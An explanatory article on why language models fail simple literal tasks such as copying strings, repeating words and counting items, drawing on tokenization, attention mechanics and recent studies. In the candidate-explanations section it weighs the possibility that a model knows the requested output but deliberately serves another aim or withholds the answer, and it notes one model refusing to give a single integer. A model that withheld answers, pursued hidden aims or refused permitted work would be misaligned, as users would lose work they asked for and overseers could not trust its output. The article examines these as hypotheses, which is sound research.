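# Why language models fail at simple literal tasks, and what the failures say about their goals

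## What a trivially specified task is and why failing one is puzzling

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The strongest models now solve research-level problems in mathematics, but they sometimes fail at tasks that take one line to state and that anyone could check.

Copying is an example. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models of June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to copy strings of a's and b's, in which about 95% of the letters were a's. The strings ran from roughly 130 to 4,000 letters, well within the models' input limits. Across this and similar copying tests, all five models got a substantial share of the strings wrong, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs. Yet language models had reached gold-medal standard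 in olympiad mathematics a year earlier.

Three of the five models ran with written reasoning switched off or set low, so the results don't show their best performance. Newer models also do better on easy questions in general. However, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the five best models of November answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only about 86% of question groups when every repeat and close variant had to be right. Exact copying also has practical uses. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) lists legal clauses, quoted scientific evidence, code and encoded configuration values as text that a small deviation can make unusable.

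### The definition, and what it leaves out

A trivially specified task is a task whose correct output one short instruction fixes, and whose result a program can check mechanically. Four examples:

- Copy a string. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, told models to "Output ONLY the enclosed string, character by character, with absolutely nothing else".
- Repeat something a stated number of times, such as the word "blue" forty times. Copying a run of one letter comes close to this, since the only hard part is knowing when to stop. Asked to copy 300 b's, the model Qwen3.5 once wrote 79,984 characters.
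- Count. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, put between 3 and 15 items in square brackets and asked how many there were.
- Obey a format rule: use no commas, answer in lower case, reply with one integer and no other text.

In the copying tests that Guo and colleagues ran, models failed even when the scoring allowed for technicalities such as a stray quotation mark or a polite opening line. The scoring program stripped out quotation marks, spaces and introductory labels, and if several lines remained, it graded the one closest to the right length.

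A task that is trivial to specify can still be hard to carry out without error. A person copying 3,000 letters by hand would make a mistake somewhere, and when Kelly and colleagues asked four people to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of them added or dropped one. Language models' errors are odd because of where they occur. Guo and colleagues found that leading models copy random letters almost flawlessly but make mistakes on long runs of the same letter, which look simpler to a person.

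Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform at expert level on hard tasks but fail others that most people find simple. People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, points out that we can't assume the same of AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that such failures don't show that a system lacks intelligence. It treats general intelligence as the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and any finite system will have blind spots somewhere in that range. Humans can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. If this argument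 is right, failing to copy a string is little evidence of how intelligent a model is overall, and the narrower question is what caused that particular error.

### How a language model produces an answer

Before text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units that are often several characters long. The model receives these tokens instead of letters. Guo and colleagues give an example that matters for copying. One of OpenAI's tokenizers turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", and 302 b's into the same 75 copies followed by a single "bb". The length of the string is therefore represented only by the number of "bbbb" tokens and any shorter token at the end.

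Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The network is usually a transformer, and its central operation is attention, which lets it use earlier tokens when producing the next one. At the current position, the network computes a query vector q. Every token so far, including the current one, has a key vector k and a value vector v. The network scores each token by the product q·k, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one (each proportional to the exponential of its score), and takes the weighted sum of the values. Tokens whose keys best match the query get the most weight. Because this matching uses only the tokens' content, the transformer also needs a positional encoding, which represents where tokens are relative to one another.

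The network's final layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling then picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities or, at a setting called temperature zero, by always taking the most probable. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. The answer ends when the model produces a special token, and the model can mispredict that token like any other.

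This loop makes long exact outputs hard to produce. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, it has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of producing 1,000 tokens without a mistake. Some loss of accuracy with length is therefore expected. But the calculation is the same for any text with the same number of tokens, so it doesn't explain why a model would do better on random letters than on repeated ones.

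The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model is given a passage from a vast body of text with the next word missing, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights to make the actual next word more probable. In Mitchell's example in The Yale Review, a sentence breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and the model should rate "deserved" as likely and "grapes" as unlikely. Post-training then uses demonstrations, human ratings and other rewards to turn the predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests.

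Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. The reasoning consists of tokens that later steps can attend to, so a model can, for example, number the letters of a string before counting them. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its rate of consistent success on simple mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55% to 97.5%.

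### Why alignment theory has a use for such small failures

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and much of its theory concerns goals that are hard to state. In a standard thought experiment, someone tells a powerful machine to make as many paperclips as it can. The machine does exactly that, and destroys everything the person cared about but didn't mention. The danger in such stories arises because the request leaves out part of what the person wants and the machine follows it literally.

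A request to copy a string has no such gap, because its literal meaning is exactly what the user intends. When a model returns the wrong string, a careless instruction can't be the cause. The failure is also the opposite of the one in the story, because the model was not literal enough. Today's assistants mostly do act on what their users mean, but learning to look past the literal wording of a request may leave them less prepared for tasks where only that wording matters.

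Even when a request is completely specified, the training objectives may not have been. Pretraining scored the network on predicting the next token of existing text, and post-training scored it on raters' preferences and the output of reward programs. Neither score measures exactly whether the model did what the prompt asked. A failure on a trivially specified task therefore can't be explained by a badly specified prompt, but it could still come from badly specified training.

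### Candidate explanations

Several explanations are possible, and more than one may apply to the same error. They predict different results when an experimenter changes the task slightly.

Perhaps the network has no working procedure for the task. Guo and colleagues prove that, for one class of transformers, once a run of identical tokens is long enough, adding another does not change the prediction for the next token. A model of this class that correctly copies a long enough run therefore cannot stop at the end of it. (Most leading models encode position in a way the proof does not cover, though they too overrun.) If a missing procedure is the cause, accuracy should depend on whatever strains the mechanism, such as length or repetition, and hardly at all on the meaning of the text or how emphatic the instruction is. The model should fail in much the same way on every try. Changing the layout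 of the input, say by putting a number beside each letter, could help a lot. Predictions like these can turn out false. One popular explanation of miscounting is that tokenization splits the items into confusing pieces. To test it, Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models lists of random strings with about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words. All seven counted the random strings better despite the extra tokens, though it may have helped that the strings were easier to tell apart.

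A learned expectation may instead override the instruction. Training makes some outputs far more probable than others before the model receives any particular instruction (this is the model's prior), and the instruction has to outweigh that. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how strong such expectations can be. Bhatia trained a small model of the same design as ChatGPT's on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. It solved 99.9% of newly scrambled boards. But when given a board one move from finished, it played wrong moves to which it assigned over 97% probability, then tried to move a tile that could not move. Random scrambling almost never produces such a board, since only about one in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution. This experiment does not cleanly separate the two explanations,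 because the model may also have had no procedure for easy boards. Language allows a sharper test. If expectation is to blame, errors should tend towards the more common text. They seem to do so in about 8% of wrong answers, in which, according to Kelly and colleagues, models solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the changed detail. Replacing the familiar material with something unfamiliar of the same length and structure should then remove the error.

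Post-training can leave a model with habits that appear whether or not the request calls for them, such as adding an introductory sentence, silently correcting a typo, or refusing. Ait Hou and colleagues had to exclude one intermediate version of OLMo 2 from their comparison because it nearly always refused in words when asked for a single integer. If a habit comes from post-training, it should be weak or absent in the same model beforehand, and it should appear in otherwise dissimilar tasks that share its trigger. Comparing versions does not always show clearly whether post-training is the cause. Two Qwen 2.5 models did better on even-length lists than on odd-length ones right after pretraining, and instruction training widened the gap.

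The model may also be able to do the task but not do it every time. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, random sampling or an irrelevant change of wording can determine which one it produces. In that case, asking the same question twenty times should produce varied answers, often including the right one, and taking the most common answer should correct many of the errors. At temperature zero there is no random sampling, so the answers should vary across small rewordings instead. If the model had no procedure for the task, neither repeating nor rewording the question would help much.

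The model may also be aiming at something other than the requested output, which is the possibility that matters most to alignment researchers. In that case, it registers which string the user wants and could produce it, but its output serves another aim, such as keeping replies short, which training may have rewarded. If so, its errors should depend on their consequences. A model that avoids long outputs should cut short other long answers as well as long copies, and it should stop doing so when short answers are penalized, even if the task is no easier. Qwen3.5's errors do not fit an aim that simple. On repeated letters, Guo and colleagues found that it sometimes wrote far too much, sometimes stopped early, and returned nothing 112 times.

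Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to the internal activity of their seven models. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, against about 7% for a control with shuffled labels. They interpret this as a failure late in the network, where the count should become a digit, but it could also mean that the model has the answer and withholds it. The probe results alone don't show which explanation is right.

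Two models may also make the same mistake for different reasons. Qwen 2.5 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 tend to report an odd number of items as a nearby even number. Ait Hou and colleagues found that multiplying the output of one late component by −0.5 corrected 20% to 25% of these errors in two Qwen models. The same change corrected about 5% in Gemma.

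## How models copy text, and why repetition defeats them

Researchers can explain copying in more detail than any other simple task that models fail, partly because there are only two natural ways to copy text. A model can keep track of its position, or it can use the surrounding text to find the right place. Wen and colleagues argue that language models learn some of each method, and that neither works reliably.

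### Copying by position and by context

In position-based copying, the model takes item k of the copy from item k of the input. The method doesn't depend on the content of the text, so it works on any string.

Context matching uses the last few tokens of the copy instead. The model finds a place in the input where the same tokens occur and writes whatever followed them there. People do something similar when they copy a page by hand and use the last words they wrote to find their place.

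Suppose a method copies the string "ababac" using only the last three letters as context. The correct next letter is b after "aba" and c after "ababa". Both end in "aba", so the method must give the same answer each time, and one of the answers will be wrong. Position-based copying avoids this problem because after three letters it fetches the fourth, b, and after five it fetches the sixth, c.

A four-letter context would be enough for this string, since "baba" occurs in it only once, but it would fail on "abababac", where "baba" occurs twice. For any context length, some string has a longer repeat. Errors also become more likely as a pattern recurs. In "ababababac", "aba" comes before a b three times and before a c only once, so a network that averages over all the matches will favour b and drop the c.

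The amount of context needed depends on the text. By a rough calculation that treats different stretches of text as independent, a string of 1,000 random lowercase letters needs about 6 letters of context before an accidental repeat becomes unlikely. A string of the same length made of a's and b's chosen by coin flips needs about 26. If 95% of the letters are a's, as in some of the strings that Wen and colleagues gave to leading models, it needs nearly 180.

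Transformers match context with what researchers call induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. Suppose the input contains "q f t", and the copy so far ends in "f":

- In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and adds that token's identity to the vector at the current position. The vector for "t" in the input now also records that "f" came before it.
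- In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "f". The best-matching key belongs to the position with "f" on record as its predecessor, so most of the attention goes to "t".
- The head outputs the value vector of "t", which raises the probability of "t" as the next token.

Matching on three tokens works the same way, except that the earlier layer must record three predecessors. If two places in the input have the same predecessors, their keys match equally well and attention splits between them.

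Jelassi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long strings this way if no short sequence of tokens occurs twice. Ordinary prose comes fairly close to meeting that condition, and random letters come closer still, which would explain why models copy them so well.

### Why models don't simply count positions

A transformer can copy by position, but its design makes this awkward. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key vector by an angle proportional to its token's position. Position then affects the score between a query at position i and a key at position j only through the distance i − j, so a head can easily learn a rule such as "attend to the token seven places back".

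In copying, how far back the network must look depends on the length of the string. Say the input has n letters, and three marker tokens separate it from the copy. When the network is about to write letter k, the letter it needs is n + 2 places back, which is 7 places for a five-letter string and 102 for a hundred-letter one. The network therefore has to work out n, or something equivalent, before it can attend to the right letter.

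Wen and colleagues prove that every one-layer transformer whose positional encoding depends only on distances between tokens miscopies some string of 0s and 1s that is at most five symbols long. Roughly, this is because the first layer computes its query from the current token alone, before the network has gathered information from other positions. The query therefore can't contain the length of the input.

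Two layers are enough to copy a string. The first can measure each token's distance from the markers around the input, and the second can use those distances to line up letter k of the copy with letter k of the input. The paper constructs a two-layer RoPE network that copies every binary string up to a maximum length, which grows almost quadratically with the size of the network's weights.

Leading models have far more than two layers, so if they don't copy by position, it is probably because they don't learn to during training.

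Wen and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch only to copy strings of two symbols, up to 100 symbols long. Models trained on coin-flip strings, in which the two symbols were equally common, copied such strings perfectly but did badly when one symbol dominated, as context matching would. Coin-flip strings contain few long repeats, so context matching was enough to copy them perfectly in training, and there was no pressure to learn anything better. Models trained on lopsided strings instead could copy almost any kind of string within the range of lengths used in training, but still failed on longer ones. The results were the same for all four standard ways of handling position that the team tried.

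The team also examined the attention in a two-layer RoPE model as it miscopied a 100-symbol string, a length within its training range. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the input, as position-based copying would require, and some went to tokens at a fixed distance, as in an induction head. In the second layer, the model attended to the correct symbol but also, at regular intervals, to wrong symbols nearby. On strings longer than any in training, the attention to the markers became patchy and then broke down. The model had apparently learned a way of tracking position that worked only at familiar lengths, along with context matching that repetition could confuse.

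This evidence comes from one tiny model that only copied text. The team could not inspect the internals of the leading models, so it is a conjecture that they use the same mixture. If they do, their accuracy should fall both with length and with repetition.

### Tests on leading models

To test the effect of length, Wen and colleagues used the lopsided strings of a's and b's and a second kind of string, which has repetition at every scale. They built each string of the second kind by starting with a single symbol and repeatedly replacing the string s with s + c + s, where c is a random symbol. Starting from 0, this might give 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010. Almost any short stretch of such a string occurs in many places, and the symbol that follows it varies.

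Some tokenizers merge neighbouring digits, which could itself have caused errors. The team therefore wrote 0 as 000 and 1 as 111 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that every symbol was exactly one token.

A third task looked more like real work. The models received 200 to 500 sensor readings from a simulated experiment, such as a swinging pendulum or a train of pulses, and had to return them as a Python list. Each signal repeated exactly every 2 to 10 readings, so most matches lead to the correct next number, and the main thing context matching can't determine is where the list should end. The scoring compared only the numbers and ignored formatting errors.

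The accuracy of all five models fell as the inputs grew longer. The requests used temperature zero wherever the provider supported it, so random sampling is not the main cause.

A separate experiment varied the amount of repetition in 1,000-letter strings for three of the five models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each string began as one random block of 4 to 10 letters, repeated. The team then flipped each letter with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. Lower probabilities left more of the blocks identical.

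At every block length, all three models copied less accurately when more blocks stayed identical, which is a little surprising because those strings have fewer irregularities to get wrong. A 1,000-letter string has about 20 flipped letters at a 2% flip rate and about 200 at 20%. Context matching explains the result well. With ten-letter blocks and 2% flips, around 82 of the 100 blocks are intact. When a model reaches a flipped letter, the letters before it match dozens of intact blocks, all of which continue with the unflipped letter.

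However, a model with a learned preference for regular text would make the same mistake by silently correcting the flipped letter. The experiment supports the conjecture but doesn't rule out this explanation.

### What practice and a different positional encoding change

Practice on the task helps less than one might expect. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, on lopsided strings, and it still failed to copy reliably. (Fine-tuning is a common way to check whether a model lacks an ability or just isn't showing it.)

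The largest of the team's own language models learned to copy, but only for a limited range of lengths. The team pretrained this 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text, then fine-tuned it on 200,000 copying examples. With RoPE, it copied 99.6% of lopsided strings correctly at about 1,000 tokens, the longest it had trained on. At twice that length it copied 26.8% correctly, and at four times it got none right.

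The team's remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position, and a line break starts a new row. If the input is on one line and the copy is on a later line, letter k of the copy is in the same column as letter k of the input, or a fixed number of columns away. This offset doesn't depend on the string's length, and one layer can carry out the rule "attend to the same column in the row above". One-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those they were trained on.

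With the same change, the 1.4-billion-parameter language model scored 100% on lopsided strings at about 2,000 tokens, 92% at 4,000 and 61.8% at 8,000. Its scores on common-sense reasoning tests were about the same as with RoPE. The improvement on strings with repetition at every scale is less clear, because the paper's tables disagree. For the same model and settings, the main results give 100% at 1,000 tokens and an appendix gives 66%. Both are well above the RoPE model's score of about 20% or less.

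This is good evidence that the positional encoding causes much of the failure in these models, since the pretraining text and the copying examples were the same and only the encoding differed. The method depends on line breaks, and without them it behaves much like RoPE. Another version learns where rows should begin, and it kept its advantage when a test replaced the line break with an asterisk.

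### Long runs of one letter

If every letter in the string is the same, context matching always supplies the right letter, and only the stopping point is in doubt.

Guo and colleagues gave leading models strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. Some strings were random, some consisted of blocks averaging about 100 identical letters, and some were one letter repeated. The team ran 50 trials for each type at each length. Almost all the errors were on the two types with repetition.

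Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran with written reasoning disabled. GPT-5.5 ran both without it and at medium effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at low and medium effort.

When asked for 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984, and it probably stopped only because the program cut it off at 20,000 tokens. If each token held four b's, the reply was 19,996 tokens long. Qwen3.5's 112 empty replies also fit the idea that repetition is the problem: 69 were for single-letter strings, 43 were for strings with long blocks, and none were for random strings. But Qwen3.5 could not write out its reasoning here, so these examples don't show what it would do if it could number the letters first.

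A model copying a run of identical tokens has trouble stopping at the right point because attention returns a weighted average of value vectors. If every token in the run has the same value vector, the average over the run is that vector, however the weights are distributed. RoPE and most other positional encodings act only on the weights, so they can't distinguish one token in the run from the next.

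Some information about length can still get through, because the run shares the attention with other tokens. Suppose that a marker at the start and n identical letters all get equal weight. The marker's share is then 1/(n + 1), and a later layer could in principle work out n from it. But going from 300 letters to 301 changes that share by only about 0.00001. (Counting suffers from the same collapse.)

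### How rounding can hide the end of a run

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a difference that small can round to zero. Guo and colleagues use this to prove that some transformers cannot stop at the end of a long run.

A computer that keeps four significant bits can represent every whole number up to 16, but only the even ones between 16 and 32. If it adds up attention weights one at a time, each equal to 1, the sum rises normally until it reaches 16. The next addition should give 17, which is halfway between 16 and 18, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 16. Every later addition is rounded the same way, so the marker's share stays at 1/16 whether the run has 15 letters or 80,000.

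The proof extends this from a single sum to a whole network:

- With numbers of p bits, adding the same amount over and over stops changing the sum after at most 2^p additions. Both sums that attention needs, the total weight and the weighted total of the values, therefore stall on a long enough run of identical tokens.
- Once they stall, every later token in the run leaves the first layer with exactly the same vector. The second layer then receives a run of identical vectors, so its sums stall too, and so on up through the network.
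- The run length at which the whole network has stalled is at most the sum, over all layers, of 2^p and the distance beyond which the layer's positional encoding stops changing.

Beyond that length, the network makes the same prediction after the last b of a copy as after the b before it. A network that gets every b right therefore keeps writing b's until it reaches its length limit. Adding heads or using longer vectors doesn't help.

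The proof covers transformers that use position only to penalize attention scores, with a penalty that eventually stops growing with distance. These include transformers with no positional encoding (NoPE), a version of ALiBi that computes its distance penalty by repeated rounded addition, and Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads can attend only to a short window of recent tokens. The proof does not cover RoPE, which most leading models use.

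With 16-bit numbers, the proof guarantees a stall only after 65,536 identical tokens for each layer, whereas Qwen3.5 failed on 300 letters. Stalls can happen much earlier. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant bits, a sum of ones gets stuck at 256. But widely used attention software adds numbers in blocks and keeps the sums at higher precision. The proof also assumes strict left-to-right addition, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument works for other ways of adding. The proof shows one way that a network can lose the end of a run, but not that this happened in Qwen3.5.

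### Small models that practised on repetition

Another possible explanation is that models rarely see long runs of one letter in training. Guo and colleagues tested small models that had often seen such runs. Their training strings had up to 2,000 letters; 80% consisted of blocks of repeated letters, 10% were a single letter throughout, and 10% were random. The table gives the percentage of strings just under 2,000 letters long that the models copied exactly, averaged over three training runs.

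| Positional encoding | Random letters | Blocks of repeated letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi, computed directly | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Sinusoidal (a wave pattern added to each token) | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Rotation of values | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first five designs did best on the random strings, even though these made up only a tenth of their training data, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the failures. The RoPE average combines very different results. The spread between runs implies that one copied about two-thirds of the single-letter strings, while the other two each copied fewer than one in ten. It seems that a RoPE model can learn to stop in the right place, but doesn't do so reliably.

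The design in the last row rotates the value vectors, so that position affects what attention returns as well as how much weight each token gets. In effect, this gives each token its distance from the last marker, as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. A token 100 places from the marker has the remainders 0, 2, 1 and 9, and its neighbour at 101 has 1, 3, 2 and 10. Two distances share all four remainders only if they differ by a multiple of 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005.

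The model in that row had only two layers, while the others had six. It copied strings of up to 5,000 letters almost perfectly, though it had trained on strings of no more than 2,000. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy on random strings dropped to 0.35%. A drop just past 5,005 is hard to explain unless the model was using the remainders to track its position in the string.

As a control, the team applied the same rotations to the queries and keys instead of the values. That model copied nothing correctly at 2,000 letters. On single-letter strings it predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end marker, much like a leading model that overruns. (In all these tests, the model received the correct copy up to each point and had to predict only the next token, so early mistakes could not accumulate.)

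### Copying passages from real documents

*When Copying Is Hard* tests models on text that people are more likely to need copied than 3,000 b's, including contracts, scientific articles, Python code and random strings that resemble encryption keys. The three models, which were small by current standards at 4 to 8 billion parameters, made frequent errors.

Some errors happened in the middle of a passage, where a model substituted a plausible but wrong token. Others happened at the end, where it kept copying the source past the point where it should have stopped. The team measured the margin between the next source token and its strongest competitor, which is the difference between their raw scores before the network converts them into probabilities. When copying was going well, the source token usually scored much higher than its competitor. When a model substituted a wrong token, the correct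 one typically scored only slightly lower. When a model copied too far, the next source token typically scored only slightly higher than its competitor, although the passage had ended.

These look like close decisions that went the wrong way, and not like the work of a model with no idea where it is in the text. The team's remedy takes advantage of this. CopyGen is an example of copy-constrained decoding, which changes how a program chooses tokens from a model's output and leaves the model itself alone. It works in three steps:

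1. It finds the longest piece of text at the end of the output so far that also occurs in the source. If the match is long enough, a small trained component decides whether to start copying.
2. It proposes a number of source tokens to copy next.
3. It runs the proposal through the model one token at a time, makes a small learned correction to each margin, and keeps tokens only up to the first one that falls below a threshold.

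This raised the share of exact copies by about 35% on average. The increase is relative, so a model that had copied 40% of passages correctly would copy 54%. Fine-tuned models gained about a further 4% from CopyGen, and writing became faster.

The method still finds its place in the source by matching context. If the source is "ababac" and the output so far is "aba", the longest match occurs twice in the source, once before a b and once before a c. CopyGen then considers both continuations and prefers the one from which it can accept more tokens. This should work well for contracts and code, where long repeats are uncommon, but it is less suited to the highly repetitive strings that leading models fail to copy.

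### Repeating one word many times

In 2023, researchers found that a chatbot told to repeat a single word forever would sometimes stop after a while and produce unrelated text, some of it memorized from its training data.

Yona and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace this to the attention sink, which is the tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention to the first token of a text. Particular neurons mark that token for later layers. They found that a long run of one repeated token activates the same neurons.

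Averaging is again the cause. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so attention returns that token's own value vector. Deep in a long run of one repeated token, nearly all attention goes to identical tokens, so the average is almost the same vector. The team checked this in Meta's LLaMa-2 with tokens such as "cat" and "the", comparing the first attention layer's output for a single token on its own with its output after a short prefix and 500 repeats of that token. The two outputs were indistinguishable.

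LLaMa-2 uses RoPE, so this result applies to a common kind of model that the rounding proof leaves out. It also suggests why a drifting model might start writing a new document, since its internal state may resemble the beginning of one. Repetition in a prompt may not always have the same effect, though. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) finds that its effect on a model's ability to retrieve information depends on where the model has to answer relative to the repeated block.

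### Words that a model could not say back

Some older copying failures involved no repeated text. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not reproduce certain strings, most famously "SolidGoldMagikarp". A model asked to repeat that string might respond with an unrelated word.

The string was a username from the discussion site Reddit, and it had its own token. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) says that such glitch tokens typically come from gaps in training. A tokenizer's vocabulary can include a string that hardly appears in the model's training text. The model gets almost no practice with that token, so the token's vector may stay close to its arbitrary starting value. Glitch tokens often have unusual vectors, for example very short ones. In such a case, attention may find the right place in the input but retrieve nothing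 that the output layer can turn back into the right token.

Later work found glitch tokens in many other models. Some are odd combinations of words, and others are meaningless strings of letters or symbols. The tokenizer has a large effect on which glitch tokens a model has, but it isn't the only factor. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 models of different sizes, which share a tokenizer, and found only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of about a third.

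Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2026. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs glitch tokens by splitting the affected text into different tokens, without retraining the model. This also makes the failure simple to diagnose. If a model can repeat a string once its tokens are different, the fault was in the original token and not in the model's ability to copy.

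## How models count, and where the count breaks down

Tokens also contribute to the best-known counting failure, miscounting the r's in "strawberry", because they hide the word's letters from the model. But models also miscount long sequences such as "a, a, a", where tokenization hides nothing. These failures have different causes, although people often treat them as one weakness. When models write out their reasoning, they usually count the letters in a word correctly, but on average they count identical items no better.

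### Counting the letters in a word

A tokenizer might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three ID numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. To count the r's in the word, the model must have learned the spelling of each token from its training text, then find the r's in each one and add them up. If the model first writes the word with spaces between the letters, the letters become separate tokens and the task gets much easier.

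Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked nine models how often a given letter occurred in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o, the strongest, was right 82.4% of the time, and the eight open models scored between 27% and 61%. Xu and Ma then tested three popular explanations and rejected them all:

- **Tokenization.** They forced the tokenizer to cut each word into single letters. The models did no better, and sometimes did worse.
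- **Too little practice with letters.** They spelled out movie reviews letter by letter and asked whether each was positive or negative. Accuracy dropped only slightly.
- **Too many different letters.** A theoretical result had suggested that this makes counting harder. Accuracy did not depend on the number of different letters in a word, though it did fall once words were longer than about ten letters.

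The tokenization test has two weaknesses. Splitting familiar words into single letters produces an unusual input, which may have cancelled any benefit from seeing the letters. Judging a spelled-out review is also a different skill from counting letters, because it requires assembling letters into words rather than taking words apart.

Reasoning helped most, bringing GPT-4o close to 100% accuracy. Fine-tuning was less useful. Training Llama 3 on letter-counting examples raised its accuracy on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. The model had apparently learned something narrower than how to inspect a word's letters. Worked examples in the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Extra training in mathematics made little difference, but models trained on code succeeded if the prompt told them to write a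 program.

Newer evidence suggests that tokenization does matter. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters how many letters a word has. Without written reasoning, accuracy was 97.7% for English words that formed a single token and 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, so the lower accuracy alone doesn't show that tokenization is the cause.

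Tokenizers cut random strings into shorter pieces than English words of the same length, with about 1.9 letters per token against 3.2, so each token hides less of the spelling. Across several tasks of this kind, Larni and colleagues found a clear difference between English and random strings in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. If models did better on more familiar text, the English words should have been easier.

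Larger models now do well on single words. With four worked examples, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 gave the right length for 95.8% of strings, compared with 69.8% for the 2-billion-parameter version. Finding characters by position in a longer text is still very hard for models of this size. When Larni and colleagues asked for the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

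The strongest models of late 2025 answered the "strawberry" question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that this is weak evidence of a general ability. It gives examples in which small changes still led to errors, such as adding an r to "strawberry" and a distracting remark in parentheses. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. The errors are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often models make such mistakes.

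Small models often don't seem to count at all. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", whatever the word was.

Models do, however, contain some information about letter counts. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) used probes to look for it in 16 models. A word in which one letter occurs three times is usually long, so a probe could predict the count from the word's length alone. After the researchers removed this clue and others like it, a probe using only the remaining clues would have been right 40.4% of the time. Probes of the models' internal activity beat that figure in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points.

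### Counting identical items

In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, took spelling out of the problem. They gave 126 model variants sequences such as "a, a, a" and asked for the number of a's as a single integer. Their measure, Stable Counting Capacity, works like a ladder:

1. The program starts at a length of 32 and picks 16 lengths at random within 20% of it, from about 26 to 38.
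2. The model counts a sequence of each length. The program averages the sizes of the errors and divides by 32.
3. If the result is below 5%, the model passes and moves on to longer sequences, for example around 64.
4. After a failure, the program tries lengths between the longest pass and the shortest failure until it has located the limit.

Varying the lengths prevents a model from passing by always giving the same number. But at a length of 32, a model could be off by one every time and still pass, since an error of 1/32 is about 3%.

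Later in 2026, a revised version of the paper replaced this test with a stricter one. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models at every length from 1 upwards and recorded only whether each answer was exactly right. They fitted two success rates to each model's results, one above 50% for shorter lengths and one below 50% for longer lengths. The model's limit is the length at which switching between the two rates fits its results best. Isolated mistakes have little effect on this measure, which is useful because nearly every model was right again at some length after its first mistake.

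Every scan with a clear result found a limit. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4. The median model reached its limit at 0.045% of the amount of text it could accept.

Accuracy drops suddenly near a model's limit. Claude Fable 5 was right at almost every length up to 317, then failed within a narrow range of lengths. In a typical model, accuracy falls from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths about a tenth the size of its limit. When Dai and Fan repeated the scans near the limits of nine models that don't let users turn off random sampling, each model's limit varied by only 0.7% to 6%. Scans that started at short lengths could differ from one another by 20% to 30%.

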